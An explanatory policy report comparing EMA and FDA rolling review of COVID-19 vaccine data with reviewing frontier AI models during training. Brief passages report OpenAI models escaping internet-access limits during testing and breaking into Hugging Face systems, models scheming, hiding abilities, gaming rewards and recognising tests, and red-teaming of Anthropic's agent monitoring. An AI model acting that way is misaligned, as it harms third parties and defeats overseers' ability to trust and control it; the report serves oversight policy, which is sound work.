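# Rolling review of AI safety evidence during training: lessons from COVID-19 vaccines

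## What rolling review is and why it might suit AI testing

In a rolling review, a regulator assesses evidence on a new medicine in batches as it arrives, before the application is complete. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed COVID-19 vaccine data this way in 2020, so little remained to check when the last trial results came in. People who test artificial intelligence for danger also have to be thorough and quick, and in principle they could use the same method to review safety evidence on a powerful model while its developer is still training it. Nobody has an established procedure for this, though some parts of one exist as pilots or on paper.

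A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its day, usually reaches external testers (government bodies or independent organisations that test a developer's model) when it is finished or nearly so. Each extra day of testing would then delay the release, and it seems that the extra testing often doesn't happen. Some testers had only days with a model in mid-2026 where they used to have weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), and several of them often share one connection with a cap on its use, which rules out large tests even in the days they have. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that too little access, information and time can make the evaluations less rigorous. Testers can't simply insist on more, because developers let them in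 voluntarily. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the testing organisation METR, told Axios that as a result "you have to stay on their good side."

### The same work on two calendars

Medicines ordinarily go through complete-file review, in which assessment begins only after the company has submitted all the evidence on the product's effectiveness, safety and quality together. For example, a hypothetical vaccine might have three batches of evidence: laboratory results that are ready at the end of month 1 and take one month to assess, factory records that are ready at the end of month 3 and take two months, and results from the main trial that are ready at the end of month 6 and take one month. Under complete-file review, the assessors start at the end of month 6 and finish four months later, at the end of month 10. Under rolling review, they assess each batch as it arrives. They finish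 the laboratory results at the end of month 2 and the factory records at the end of month 5, so when the trial results arrive they have only one month's work left and finish at the end of month 7.

The assessors do four months of work either way. Rolling review saves three months because they assess the first two batches during the trial instead of after it. This saving assumes that most of the work isn't in the last batch and that nothing arriving late forces the assessors to redo the early ones. If the factory changed its process in month 5, for example, part of the saving would be lost.

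A vaccine file contains laboratory data, data from trials in people, and manufacturing data. The laboratory data, which regulators call non-clinical data, come from studies in cells and animals. The trials in people have three phases. Phase 1 gives the vaccine to a few dozen volunteers, mainly to look for harm and find a dose. Phase 2 enrolls hundreds and measures the immune response more carefully. Phase 3 enrolls thousands or tens of thousands, gives some of them a placebo or another comparison product, and counts who falls ill. The manufacturing data cover the ingredients and the production process, and must show that the product leaving the factory matches the one used in the trials. When EMA opened its first rolling review of a COVID-19 vaccine, the one from AstraZeneca and the University of Oxford, the first batch of data contained only laboratory studies, and the large trials were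 still running.

The process ends with a licence, which EU law calls a marketing authorisation. Two other kinds of permission also mattered in 2020. Under a conditional marketing authorisation, the EU licenses a product on incomplete data and legally requires the company to supply the rest. Under an emergency use authorization (EUA), the FDA allows an unlicensed product to be used during a declared emergency.

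### How a developer makes a frontier model

The first stage of training is pretraining, in which the developer feeds the model a huge amount of text. Software adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, a little at a time so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. The result is a general text predictor that has learned a great deal but does not reliably do what a user asks.

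Post-training turns that predictor into an assistant, or into an agent that carries out tasks on its own with software tools. Developers give the model example answers to imitate (supervised fine-tuning) and set it tasks and reward success (reinforcement learning). The process is much less orderly than the word "stage" suggests. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), a call by an independent testing organisation for outside scrutiny of post-training, describes what can happen when a model learns to collect rewards without doing the task. The developer may fix the faulty scoring, return to a point before the problem began and branch off from there, or it may continue and add new training data to overwrite the behaviour. A reviewer who examined the model in the third week could therefore find that the released version descends from a different branch.

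Safeguards limit misuse and include trained refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, and monitoring of users. Developers train refusals into the model during post-training and put the filters and monitors around it, so safeguards aren't a separate third step. Release also tends to happen in stages, often to the company's own staff first, then trusted partners, then the public.

Throughout training, developers save copies of the model, called snapshots or checkpoints. These make rolling review of AI technically conceivable, because a tester can run a snapshot and question it much like a finished model. But it is unclear how far the answers will hold for the finished model, because training is meant to change the model between snapshots. A vaccine's developer, by contrast, has normally settled the vaccine's contents before the large trials start, and uses manufacturing data to show that they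 stay the same.

Release is also a less clear boundary for AI than for vaccines. Hardly anyone except trial volunteers receives an unlicensed vaccine, whereas AI developers use unreleased models inside their own companies. In July 2026, during safety testing, OpenAI's models got around limits on their internet access and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing the final snapshot could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The case for early review therefore rests only partly on faster release, since some of the harm that testers want to prevent can occur before release.

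### What external testers look for

Most testing so far has concerned dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or could attack computer networks by itself. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a 2025 report from an industry body of AI developers, sorts the methods by how closely they approximate the real threat. The cheapest is a relative assessment, which compares the new model's scores on standard question sets with those of an older model that the developer has already judged safe. A bottleneck assessment tests the particular skill that experts think novices would need to cause serious harm but lack, such as competence in laboratory work. In a threat simulation, novices attempt a harmless stand-in for a sequence of steps, some with the model's help and some without, and the testers measure the difference. Simulations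 give the most direct evidence of risk, but they cost so much that running one on every model may not be feasible.

These tests are meant to find out what a model can do, so refusals interfere with them. A model that refuses to answer may still have knowledge that a determined user could extract. Developers therefore sometimes give testers a version that does not refuse.

A harmful tendency is something a model is inclined to do when it has the choice, such as deceiving its users or gaming its tests. Apollo Research worries most about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend and hides its intentions or abilities from them. Tendencies are harder to test than capabilities because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so testers must guess how the same model would behave unobserved.

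Apollo Research also suggests that signs of scheming may appear partway through post-training but no longer be visible by the end. It says it is very uncertain about this, and it has an interest in the answer because it intends to carry out such assessments itself. If it is right, testers of snapshots might see things they could not find in the finished model, however long they had. This would differ from the rolling review of vaccines, which let EMA's assessors read evidence sooner but did not give them evidence that would have been missing from the file later.

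The third target is weak safeguards. Testers act as attackers and try to talk or trick the model past its refusals and filters. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute), lists safeguards as a separate testing area, alongside misuse, autonomy and effects on society. Testers can hardly judge the full set of safeguards before the developer has assembled it, so in a rolling review of an AI model these results would probably be among the last to arrive, as the phase 3 results were for the vaccines.

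### Early review, lower standards and early approval

In a rolling review, assessors start reading the evidence before the file is complete. People often confuse this with two other things that happened at about the same time in 2020: accepting weaker evidence than normal, and allowing a product into use while some of the evidence is still outstanding. Rolling review does not in itself involve either. EMA announced at the outset that it would complete its assessment to its usual standards for quality, safety and effectiveness, and that it could not yet draw any conclusion about the vaccine, having only started to read the laboratory data.

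Rolling review is easy to confuse with early approval because the same COVID-19 vaccines went through both. In the EU, they had a rolling review and then received a conditional marketing authorisation, which is a form of early approval. In the United States, they first came into use under emergency use authorisations. For these, the law requires that a product "may be effective" and that its likely benefits outweigh its risks, which is a lower standard than for a full licence. But when a regulator reviews evidence is separate from how much evidence it requires. It can review on a rolling basis and then refuse the product, or wait for the complete file and then approve on thin evidence.

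AI testing already involves some lowering of evidence standards and some early approval, but not much rolling review. When testers get three days for work that needs three weeks, the standard of evidence has dropped. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers who begin limited deployments, for instance to trusted partners, while they continue their own evaluations. This is early approval, and it may be quite sensible where the risk depends on wide access and the developer can withdraw the model quickly. In a rolling review, testers would work on snapshots of the model during training, which would move part of the work earlier without changing the developer's or the regulator's bar for release.

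Rolling review would also leave open whether a government should have the power to delay a release at all. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) accepts that worries about AI and cybersecurity are legitimate but calls mandatory government approval the wrong response. Rolling review could partly address the objection that approval slows innovation, but it can't address the objection that approval doesn't improve safety unless the tests are good.

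### How far the idea has got for AI

Comparisons between AI and drug regulation are common. Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) used interviews with 20 experts to examine how well FDA-style oversight would suit the large general-purpose models that other AI products run on. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order that would require advanced systems to be "proven safe" before release, and compared this to the FDA's review of medicines. The White House later appeared to soften the position. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, cites medicines among the precedents for mandatory vetting and wants evaluations to run continuously through development. Sexton also gives a reason not to copy the FDA wholesale: developers release new models every few months,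 and the agency can take years to act.

These comparisons mostly borrow from medicine the requirement for approval before sale. A search found no AI proposals that refer to the rolling review of vaccines by name, though some may exist. The closest ideas are staged certification and outside assessment of training runs. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a form of staged certification, modelled on the approval of aircraft types, in which the regulator and the developer agree during training on the tests that the finished model must pass. Apollo Research proposes that outside assessment run alongside training, so that, in its view, it need not delay release. The AI Security Institute had earlier suggested a looser version, with tests at intervals across a model's life whenever the risk seemed likely to have risen.

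Practice has moved a little in the same direction. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, recommend that external testers work continuously inside AI companies with access like an employee's. They count two trials so far. In March 2026, one METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents. METR and Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) judged the programme much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that the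 programme fell short of Altman's pledge.

Stationing outsiders at an AI developer does not by itself change when the model is assessed. *The Frontier Scenario*, a fictional account by Americans for Responsible Innovation of how the advocacy group's 2026 proposals might work, places 10 to 12 federal examiners at an imaginary developer, where they know about its next model for months. This is still complete-file review, because the evaluation excludes training and a separate federal team gets 30 days with the model once it is finished.

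## How the European Medicines Agency reviewed vaccine data in batches

EMA's plan for health emergencies already included rolling review before COVID-19. When EMA opened its review of the AstraZeneca vaccine, it noted that it had already used the procedure for remdesivir, an antiviral drug. The BioNTech and Pfizer vaccine, later sold as Comirnaty, was the second vaccine to enter rolling review and the first to be licensed. Its review is a good example because EMA's *Assessment report Comirnaty* (2021) gives a date for nearly every step.

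### Who does the reviewing

EMA coordinates the assessment of medicines, and experts from the national regulators carry out much of it. Its human medicines committee (CHMP) has members from all 27 EU countries and gives an opinion on whether to license each medicine. Two lead assessors from different member states, the rapporteur and co-rapporteur, examine the data first, according to *European Medicines Agency (EMA) has started Second Rolling Review Procedure*, a notice from Germany's vaccine regulator, the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut. For the BioNTech vaccine, they were Filip Josephson and Jean-Michel Race. The European Commission then decides on the licence, which covers the whole EU.

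For the pandemic, EMA added a task force of experts in fields such as virology, vaccines and clinical trials. The task force decided whether a product could enter rolling review, discussed the lead assessors' reports and advised the committee, which still adopted every opinion itself.

### Getting in

The task force confirmed on 24 July 2020 that BioNTech's vaccine was eligible for rolling review, but did not agree to start until 25 September. EMA based the decision to start on laboratory studies and early trials in adults, which suggested that the vaccine triggered antibodies and immune cells (T cells) that target the virus. So a product needed some sign that it might work in people before the review could start, though nobody yet knew whether this one prevented illness.

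Companies also had to pay an upfront fee of €148,400, half the basic fee for a full application, according to Citeline's *Pandemic Expected To Drive Rolling Review Upsurge At EMA*.

Developers could also ask EMA for scientific advice on how to design their studies, which was separate from rolling review of evidence that already existed. In *COVID-19*, a press release on its fast-track procedures, EMA promised to give this advice free and within 20 days instead of the usual 40 to 70. BioNTech did not ask the committee for scientific advice, so a company could evidently go through rolling review without getting it first.

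### Two batches and an application

With each batch, a company had to send an application form, an overview of the new data, and answers to a running list of questions still open from earlier cycles (Roussanov, Tsang and Sideri, 2020, *EMA Guidance on fast-tracking the development and approval of treatments and vaccines*). The lead assessors then wrote a report and circulated it to the committee, its peer reviewers and the task force. They revised it jointly, the task force discussed it, and the committee adopted an interim opinion. A cycle usually produced new questions, which the company would ideally answer in its next batch.

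BioNTech's vaccine went through two such cycles before the formal application.

| Submission | Main contents | Assessment began | First assessor's report | Committee's opinion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First batch | Laboratory (non-clinical) data | 6 October 2020 | 22 October | Interim, 6 November |
| Second batch | Manufacturing and quality data | 7 November | 19 November | Interim, 30 November |
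| Formal application | The complete file, including clinical data | 1 December | 16 December | Final, 21 December |

EMA had said that each cycle would take around two weeks, depending on the amount of data, but the first took 31 days and the second 23. The lead assessor needed roughly two weeks to produce a first report, and the rest of the time went on revision, discussion and adoption. EMA shortened those steps where it could. For example, the committee adopted the first interim opinion through a 24-hour written procedure.

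Each stage followed the last almost immediately. BioNTech delivered the manufacturing data on the day the committee adopted its opinion on the laboratory data, and applied for a licence on the day of the second interim opinion. The batches were probably less neatly separated than the table suggests, because EMA's list of steps leaves out additional material the company sent during an assessment. The list shows no separate cycle for the human trials, but the assessors may well have seen some of those results before December.

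Inspections ran alongside the data review. Inspectors visited a contract research organisation in Germany from 3 to 6 November to check its laboratory practice. Between 20 November and 2 December they assessed two American sites remotely, one that made the vaccine's active ingredient and one that tested the product. They issued the results for the American sites on 15 December, two weeks after the formal assessment began.

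### What was still open at application

EMA (2020) announced the application on 1 December and said that an opinion could follow within weeks if the data were robust and complete enough. It said this timetable was "only possible because EMA has already reviewed some data". The assessors still had to evaluate the full results of the phase 3 trial, weigh the vaccine's benefits against its risks, and agree on the product information and the plan for monitoring side effects.

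The assessors also had unresolved issues with the manufacturing data, even though the committee had just adopted an interim opinion on them. During the procedure they raised several major objections, EMA's term for problems serious enough to block a licence. One was about whether the factories and testing sites complied with good manufacturing practice. Another was that BioNTech had made the trial vaccine with one process and would make the commercial vaccine with another, so it had to show that the two products were comparable, including in RNA quality. A third was the lack of validation data showing that the commercial factory could make the finished vaccine consistently.

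EMA's specialists in biological medicines met on 15, 16 and 18 December, and the company gave them its explanation on 16 December. EMA resolved the manufacturing-practice objection after receiving further information from the sites and inspectors. It accepted the other answers in part and obliged the company to provide what was missing.

EMA originally planned to conclude its review on 29 December but moved the date to 21 December. BioWorld's *EMA accelerates assessment of Pfizer Biontech COVID-19 vaccine* attributes the change to public and political pressure. Walder Wyss' *COVID-19 Vaccine* (2020), a law firm's notice, attributes it to the company having sent the additional data the committee had requested. Both explanations can be true, since pressure can bring a meeting forward, but the committee could hardly have used the earlier date without the data.

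Critics still thought EMA was slow, because the United Kingdom and the United States had cleared the vaccine a few weeks earlier. *EMA's response to the COVID-19 pandemic* (Wathion, 2023), a personal account by the agency's former deputy executive director, attributes the delay to the scope of the EU licence. The British authorisation at first applied to a limited number of production lots, and the FDA checked test results for each lot before distribution. EMA's opinion covered all future production, so the committee wanted more assurance that the factories would keep making the same product. Wathion was defending a former employer, but the major objections on manufacturing are consistent with this explanation.

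On 21 December the committee recommended a conditional marketing authorisation by consensus, and the Commission granted it the same day. By then the trial had shown that the vaccine reduced symptomatic COVID-19. Wathion lists several questions still unanswered when the first vaccines were licensed, including how long protection lasted, whether vaccination stopped people from passing on the virus, and how the vaccines would work in children.

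### How much time it saved

The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Time of COVID-19 vaccines authorisation in the EU* (2023) reports that the first four vaccines were authorised 21, 36, 17 and 23 days after application. The table also shows the time each vaccine had already spent in rolling review. For Moderna, AstraZeneca and Janssen, the rolling review start dates and application dates are the days EMA announced them.

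| Vaccine | Rolling review began | Application | Authorisation | Days from start to application | Days from application to authorisation | Days in total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BioNTech/Pfizer | 6 October 2020 | 30 November 2020 | 21 December 2020 | 55 | 21 | 76 |
| Moderna | 16 November 2020 | 1 December 2020 | 6 January 2021 | 15 | 36 | 51 |
| AstraZeneca | 1 October 2020 | 12 January 2021 | 29 January 2021 | 103 | 17 | 120 |
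| Janssen | 1 December 2020 | 16 February 2021 | 11 March 2021 | 77 | 23 | 100 |

AstraZeneca's vaccine spent the longest in rolling review and needed the fewest days after application, while Moderna's spent only 15 days in rolling review and needed the most days afterwards. We would expect this pattern if reading data early reduces the work left at the end, though four vaccines are too few to prove it. Moderna's vaccine also had the shortest total review time, so a long rolling review is not an advantage in itself. Assessors spent much of the rolling review period waiting for trial results.

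BioNTech's vaccine was under review for 76 days, 55 before the company applied and 21 after. The usual comparison is with the standard timetable of up to 210 days of active assessment. Comparing only the 21 days with the 210 exaggerates the effect of rolling review, because it leaves out the earlier 55. However, the 210 days exclude the time a company takes to answer questions, while the 76 days include it. The Paul-Ehrlich-Institut says a standard evaluation normally takes considerably more than a year in total.

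Rolling review was only one reason for the speed. EMA also held extra meetings, gave COVID-19 products priority over other work, and let the company supply some of the data after authorisation. If the assessors had worked just as fast but started only when the complete file arrived, the 55 days of earlier cycles would have come after 30 November, and the opinion would have moved from 21 December to roughly mid-February. The assessors could have read some of the material in parallel, so rolling review probably saved somewhat less than eight weeks.

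This is close to what EMA's other fast route, accelerated assessment, would have given. Under that route, the agency waits for the complete file and then reviews it in at most 150 days instead of 210. Roussanov and colleagues reported in May 2020 that EMA thought it could cut this to 80 days or less with good data. An 80-day review starting from BioNTech's application would have ended in the second half of February.

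### Whether a completed cycle bound the agency

Completing a review cycle does not appear to have committed EMA to anything. When EMA opened the BioNTech review, it warned, as it had for AstraZeneca's vaccine, that it could not yet draw a conclusion on safety or effectiveness. Each interim opinion covered one part of the file, and the committee based its final opinion on all the data together.

The committee adopted its interim opinion on the manufacturing data on 30 November, but EMA's specialists kept meeting with the company over the next three weeks to ask about the same subject. This suggests that the interim opinion had not settled the matter.

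EMA's current rules support the same conclusion. In *Acceleration of regulatory procedures during public health emergencies* (2025), the section on rolling review contains no provision that commits EMA to the outcome of a cycle. The task force and lead assessors can ask for more data at any time. If a product no longer meets the entry criteria, or the company isn't producing data as planned, the task force can withdraw it from rolling review with the agreement of the committee and the lead assessors. These rules are only indirect evidence about 2020, but nothing in the BioNTech procedure contradicts them.

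An interim opinion still mattered in practice. The final assessment takes longer when assessors have more data left to examine, so the short timetable in December depended on their not having to redo earlier work. EMA was free to reopen a question, but doing so would have used up some of the time saved. An AI tester who gave provisional findings on a snapshot would be in a similar position. The tester would not be formally committed to the findings, but the release schedule would depend on them holding up.

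### How missing evidence became an obligation

After a rolling review, a company can apply for either a standard or a conditional authorisation. BioNTech applied for a conditional one. This required the committee to find that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks, that the company would probably be able to supply comprehensive data later, and that the vaccine met an unmet medical need. The committee also had to find that the benefit of having the vaccine immediately outweighed the risk of not yet having all the data.

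The licence then lists what the company still owes. Sweeney (2020), in *Update on COVID-19 vaccine development and evaluation*, a presentation by an EMA official, described these conditions as "legally binding and with defined timelines". BioNTech's licence had six of them, which EU law calls specific obligations. They included:

- **Factory validation, due March 2021.** BioNTech had to supply more evidence that its manufacturing process gave consistent results. When the committee gave its opinion, it had a validation plan and a summary report on a single production lot.
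- **A new ingredient, due July 2021.** The vaccine's RNA travels inside tiny fat particles, and one of the fats, ALC-0315, was new to medicines. BioNTech had to explain in more detail how it was made and controlled, with interim reports in January and April.
- **The final trial report, due December 2023.** The phase 3 trial had to continue so that researchers could follow participants for two years, and BioNTech had to submit the full report.

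Some of the obligations were very detailed. For example, EMA named particular laboratory analyses of the RNA and asked for monthly interim reports on some of them. It had agreed detailed plans with the company before giving its opinion, and expected the manufacturing data to arrive gradually between March and July 2021.

EMA also gave BioNTech an exemption with an expiry date. EU law normally requires quality-control testing of each production lot within Europe, but some of BioNTech's testing sites were in the United States. The committee allowed the company to rely on those sites until 31 August 2021, with a progress report due in March. BioNTech had to have European testing in place by the August deadline.

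A conditional authorisation comes up for renewal every year, when the regulator can check what the company has delivered. EMA's *Assessment report on the annual renewal of the conditional marketing authorisation* covers the first such check on Comirnaty, in 2021.

This arrangement suits late evidence that is unlikely to change the decision. In December 2020 the committee judged that the gaps in the manufacturing data were unlikely to make the vaccine unsafe, partly because people in the phase 3 trial had received vaccine with the same kinds of impurity, so it could reasonably let people have the vaccine while the company filled the gaps. Setting a due date would not have been enough if the committee had lacked evidence that the vaccine worked.

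### What it cost in staff

EMA and the heads of the national agencies reviewed their own performance from January 2020 to May 2023 in *COVID-19 Lessons learned*. They concluded that rolling review had been a key tool that EMA should keep for future crises, but that it had considerably increased the workload. Assessors had to read data continuously and to very short deadlines, often on several products at once. EMA was already short of people. Wathion recalls that it had only just finished moving from London to Amsterdam after Brexit, and had lost staff and some expertise.

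The agencies counted 58 rolling review packages for vaccines and treatments: 9 in 2020, 31 in 2021, 12 in 2022 and 6 in 2023. The number peaked in 2021, after the first vaccines were in use. From 2020 to 2023, the agencies also counted 13 initial applications for marketing authorisation.

Some of this effort was wasted because companies sometimes entered rolling review too early and then couldn't supply the key data. Companies also changed their submission dates, often late and more than once. National agencies reserved a team for each planned date, and when the date changed, that team could not take on other assessments. AI testers would probably face the same problem whenever a training run fell behind schedule.

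HMA-EMA found that remote inspections were as demanding of staff as inspections in person. But the disruption to other work seems to have been limited. Most authorisation procedures, including those for medicines unrelated to COVID-19, started and finished without significant delay. The strain appeared mainly in scientific advice for other medicines, where a backlog built up later in the pandemic. This is the agencies' assessment of themselves, though they were fairly open about what went wrong.

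The 2025 rules set stricter entry criteria for rolling review, as had been recommended. A company now needs clinical data showing that the basic idea works, and must be on course to file a complete application within about four months of the start of the review. The task force also has to consider whether enough assessors are available and inspections are feasible, and it can't accept a product with an obvious problem that would prevent timely approval. BioNTech would have met the four-month limit easily, and AstraZeneca would have met it with only a few weeks to spare.

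Drug companies want rolling review used more often outside emergencies, and Wathion called this one of the industry's most popular demands. In 2023 he said the European network was "not at all equipped" to meet it without substantial investment in money and staff. The joint review was slightly more favorable to the idea, but only for a limited number of high-priority medicines.

EU legislators have now adopted a version of rolling review. An EMA presentation on the new medicines law lists a "phased review" of data for medicines of major public health interest, and a cut in the standard assessment from 210 to 180 days. The law enters into force on 23 December 2026 (RAPS, *EU's new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month*, 2026). Most of its provisions won't apply until December 2028 (EPTRI, *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted*, 2026), so the agencies have two years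 to find the assessors.

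## How the US Food and Drug Administration reviewed vaccine data as it arrived

The FDA also saw evidence on the Pfizer and BioNTech vaccine early, but without formal cycles and interim opinions like EMA's. *Pfizer files EUA for COVID vaccine; FDA sets adcomm for 10 December* (Oakes, 2020) reports that when the companies asked for an emergency authorisation on 20 November 2020, Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, listed Europe, Japan, Australia and Canada, but not the United States, as places where the vaccine was already under rolling review.

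### Two routes

American law provides for rolling submission, but only for licence applications. If a product has fast-track status, which the FDA gives to promising products for serious conditions, the company can send finished parts of the application before the rest is ready. The company must give the FDA some clinical evidence that the product may be effective and a schedule for submitting the remaining parts. The FDA may start reviewing the parts as they arrive, but it doesn't have to, and its deadline is counted only from the day the application is complete. Pfizer and BioNTech obtained fast-track status in July 2020 but did not start a licence application until May 2021.

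The emergency route had no equivalent procedure and relied on contact between companies and the FDA during development. To test a new medicine on people in the United States, a company opens a file with the FDA, called an investigational new drug application, and adds to it as the work continues. Marks (2021), the head of the FDA centre responsible for vaccines, told senators in *Examining Our Covid-19 Response* that these contacts begin long before any formal submission.

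The FDA also told companies to submit a summary of their data at each development milestone and get its agreement before moving to the next phase, according to the June 2020 guidance reprinted in FDA's *Development, authorization and licensure of vaccines to prevent COVID-19* (2020). The October guidance, FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2020), added that the FDA wanted a detailed description of the manufacturing process at least a month before a company requested authorization, and notice within 24 hours of any interim analysis on which the company planned to base its request. In effect, the FDA was asking for data in informal batches, with the manufacturing data first and the trial results last.

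In the May 2021 update of *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19*, the FDA warned that it might decline new requests from developers who had not engaged with it throughout development. It reasoned that developers who had done so were more likely to submit complete requests, and that it could confirm their data more easily. An AI tester who first sees a model a few days before release has similar trouble confirming the developer's data.

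### Setting the standard before the results

The FDA published its standard for effectiveness in June 2020, a month before Pfizer's large trial began. A vaccine had to reduce COVID-19 by at least 50% compared with a placebo, and the lower end of the confidence interval had to be above 30%. A confidence interval is the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, so the second condition made it harder for a vaccine to pass because of a lucky result from a few cases. The same standard applied to interim analyses.

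In October the FDA added its expectations for emergency use. It asked for a median follow-up of at least two months after the last dose, meaning that researchers had followed at least half the participants for that long. It also wanted well over 3,000 vaccine recipients with at least a month's follow-up, and generally five or more severe cases of COVID-19 in the placebo group. The severe cases would help reviewers check for enhanced disease, in which a vaccine makes a later infection worse. Researchers had seen this with vaccines against related coronaviruses, though only in animals.

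The FDA's deputy director for vaccine review gave three reasons for the two months of follow-up (Fink, 2020, in *Update from the Vaccines and Related Biologics Products Advisory Committee (VRBPAC) Meeting*). Harmful immune reactions to vaccines are uncommon but generally start within six weeks. The body's first, general immune response can also protect people for a short time, so reviewers needed later data to see whether the protection came from immune memory. Two months of data would also give an early indication of whether protection was fading or vaccination was making the disease worse.

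Two months of follow-up was still a compromise. At a public meeting of the FDA's outside advisers on 22 October, the consumer representative, Sheldon Toubman, asked whether it was "a little short", since the World Health Organization recommended three (Mezher, 2020, in *FDA's COVID-19 vaccine adcomm raises questions as first readouts loom*). Fink replied that the agency had to balance getting better information against acting soon enough to make a difference to the pandemic. Some advisers thought two months was too short for vaccines based on new technologies, while others thought it was enough because monitoring after authorisation would be a better way to find rare harms. They broadly agreed that the FDA should not accept less than its guidance described.

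The guidance was formally a set of recommendations, and the FDA kept some flexibility in applying it. Marks said in early October that a median follow-up of seven weeks would not be a problem, because more safety data would accumulate during the review (Mezher, 2020, in *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House*).

### The dispute with the White House

The two-month rule mattered politically because half the participants in Pfizer's large trial could not reach two months after their second dose before the presidential election on 3 November. Pfizer gave the first doses on 27 July, so the earliest volunteers had their second dose in mid-August and reached two months in mid-October. Medical Xpress' *US agency wants 2 months safety data before approving COVID-19 vaccine* (2020) noted that President Trump had often suggested that a vaccine might be available by the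 election.

The administration held up the guidance for weeks over this requirement, according to an October 2020 article in BioCentury, a biotechnology trade publication. On 5 October the *New York Times* reported that the White House had blocked it. The next morning, Mezher recounts, the FDA included five pages of its advice to vaccine companies in the papers for the October committee meeting, and it released the full guidance hours later. In a story carried by New Hampshire Public Radio (2020), two unnamed administration officials disputed that the guidance had been blocked and said it had simply gone through review.

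The FDA published guidance setting out its standard about a month before anyone analysed the results of Pfizer's large trial. The companies already knew most of it because the agency had been giving them the same advice individually. Blocking the guidance would have kept the standard mainly from the public, who would have found it harder to tell whether the FDA later lowered it. The public would have the same difficulty if a tester and an AI developer agreed on a safety threshold privately.

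### Pfizer's trial

About 44,000 people took part in the Pfizer-BioNTech trial, and the researchers randomly assigned them to two doses of vaccine or placebo. The timing of the analyses depended on the number of COVID-19 cases among participants. Interim analyses could begin at 32 cases, and the final analysis required at least 164. The first interim analysis took place on 4 November, with 94 cases, and the final one had a data cutoff of 14 November, with 170 (Wollersheim, 2020, in *FDA Review of Efficacy and Safety of Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 Vaccine*).

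The main result came from 36,523 participants who showed no sign of infection up to a week after their second dose:

| Group | Participants | COVID-19 cases | Person-years of observation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vaccine | 18,198 | 8 | 2,214 |
| Placebo | 18,325 | 162 | 2,222 |

Person-years add up the time for which researchers observed each participant. Efficacy is one minus the ratio of the two illness rates:

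1 − (8 / 2,214) ÷ (162 / 2,222) ≈ 0.95

So the vaccine reduced illness by about 95%, with a confidence interval from 90.3% to 97.6%. This was far above the FDA's minimum.

The follow-up result was closer to the threshold and depended on which participants were counted. Median follow-up was two months for the 37,586 participants who had enrolled by 9 October. But only 43.9% of everyone who had received the vaccine by the cutoff had completed two months after the second dose, according to the agency's briefing document for its advisers (FDA, 2020). The agency based its main safety analysis on the earlier group and found nothing of concern in either group. This seems reasonable, and Marks had already said that seven weeks would be enough. Still, anyone who sets a follow-up period in advance should also specify which participants count towards it.

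After the request arrived on 20 November, the FDA's staff checked the integrity of the clinical data, verified Pfizer's analyses and ran further analyses of their own. Fink (2020), in *Emergency Use Authorization Overview and Considerations for COVID-19 Vaccines*, adds that the staff were still reviewing manufacturing and laboratory data, some of which had arrived shortly before the request. They also sent Pfizer multiple rounds of questions.

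### Why the FDA stopped adding data

When the advisers met again on 10 December to consider Pfizer's request, the data were 26 days old, and some members asked for newer figures. Fink said that the FDA had received no further datasets. He explained that preparing one takes so much work that the company and the agency could not keep adding newer data. But if either learned of anything that might affect the balance of benefits and risks, he said, they would discuss it (Oakes, 2020, in *Pfizer COVID vax gets thumbs up from FDA's VRBPAC*).

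Fink's argument was about workload, but a cutoff has other advantages. The FDA was checking Pfizer's calculations against the underlying data. If those data had changed every week, a mismatch between the FDA's results and Pfizer's could have come from either an error or new cases. A cutoff set in advance also stops a company from waiting until its results look good. A company that analyses its data repeatedly has more chances to get a good result by luck, so the June guidance required statistical corrections for interim analyses. The timing of Pfizer's final analysis depended on a number of cases chosen beforehand.

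The exception mattered almost immediately, when two people in the United Kingdom had severe allergic reactions on the first day of vaccinations there, more than three weeks after the cutoff. Oakes reports that regulators in different countries were discussing the reactions, and that the American labelling would advise people with a history of severe allergies not to have the vaccine. The FDA could respond without asking Pfizer for a new dataset.

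Moderna's vaccine is a milder example. In the main analysis, all 30 severe cases of COVID-19 were in the placebo group. One severe case in the vaccine group was reported later and still awaited confirmation when the FDA authorised the vaccine on 18 December, as Marks told the senators. A single case could hardly have reversed the conclusion, so there was little reason to delay the decision for a new analysis.

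The exception works only if someone is watching the newer data. In Pfizer's trial, a team that knew who had received the vaccine examined severe cases as they arrived and searched for others at least weekly. Their stopping rule for enhanced disease applied if severe cases were so concentrated in the vaccine group that a split at least that extreme would occur by chance no more than 5% of the time. The threshold for an alert was 11%. The FDA could therefore base its decision on frozen data while others monitored the newer data for signs of harm.

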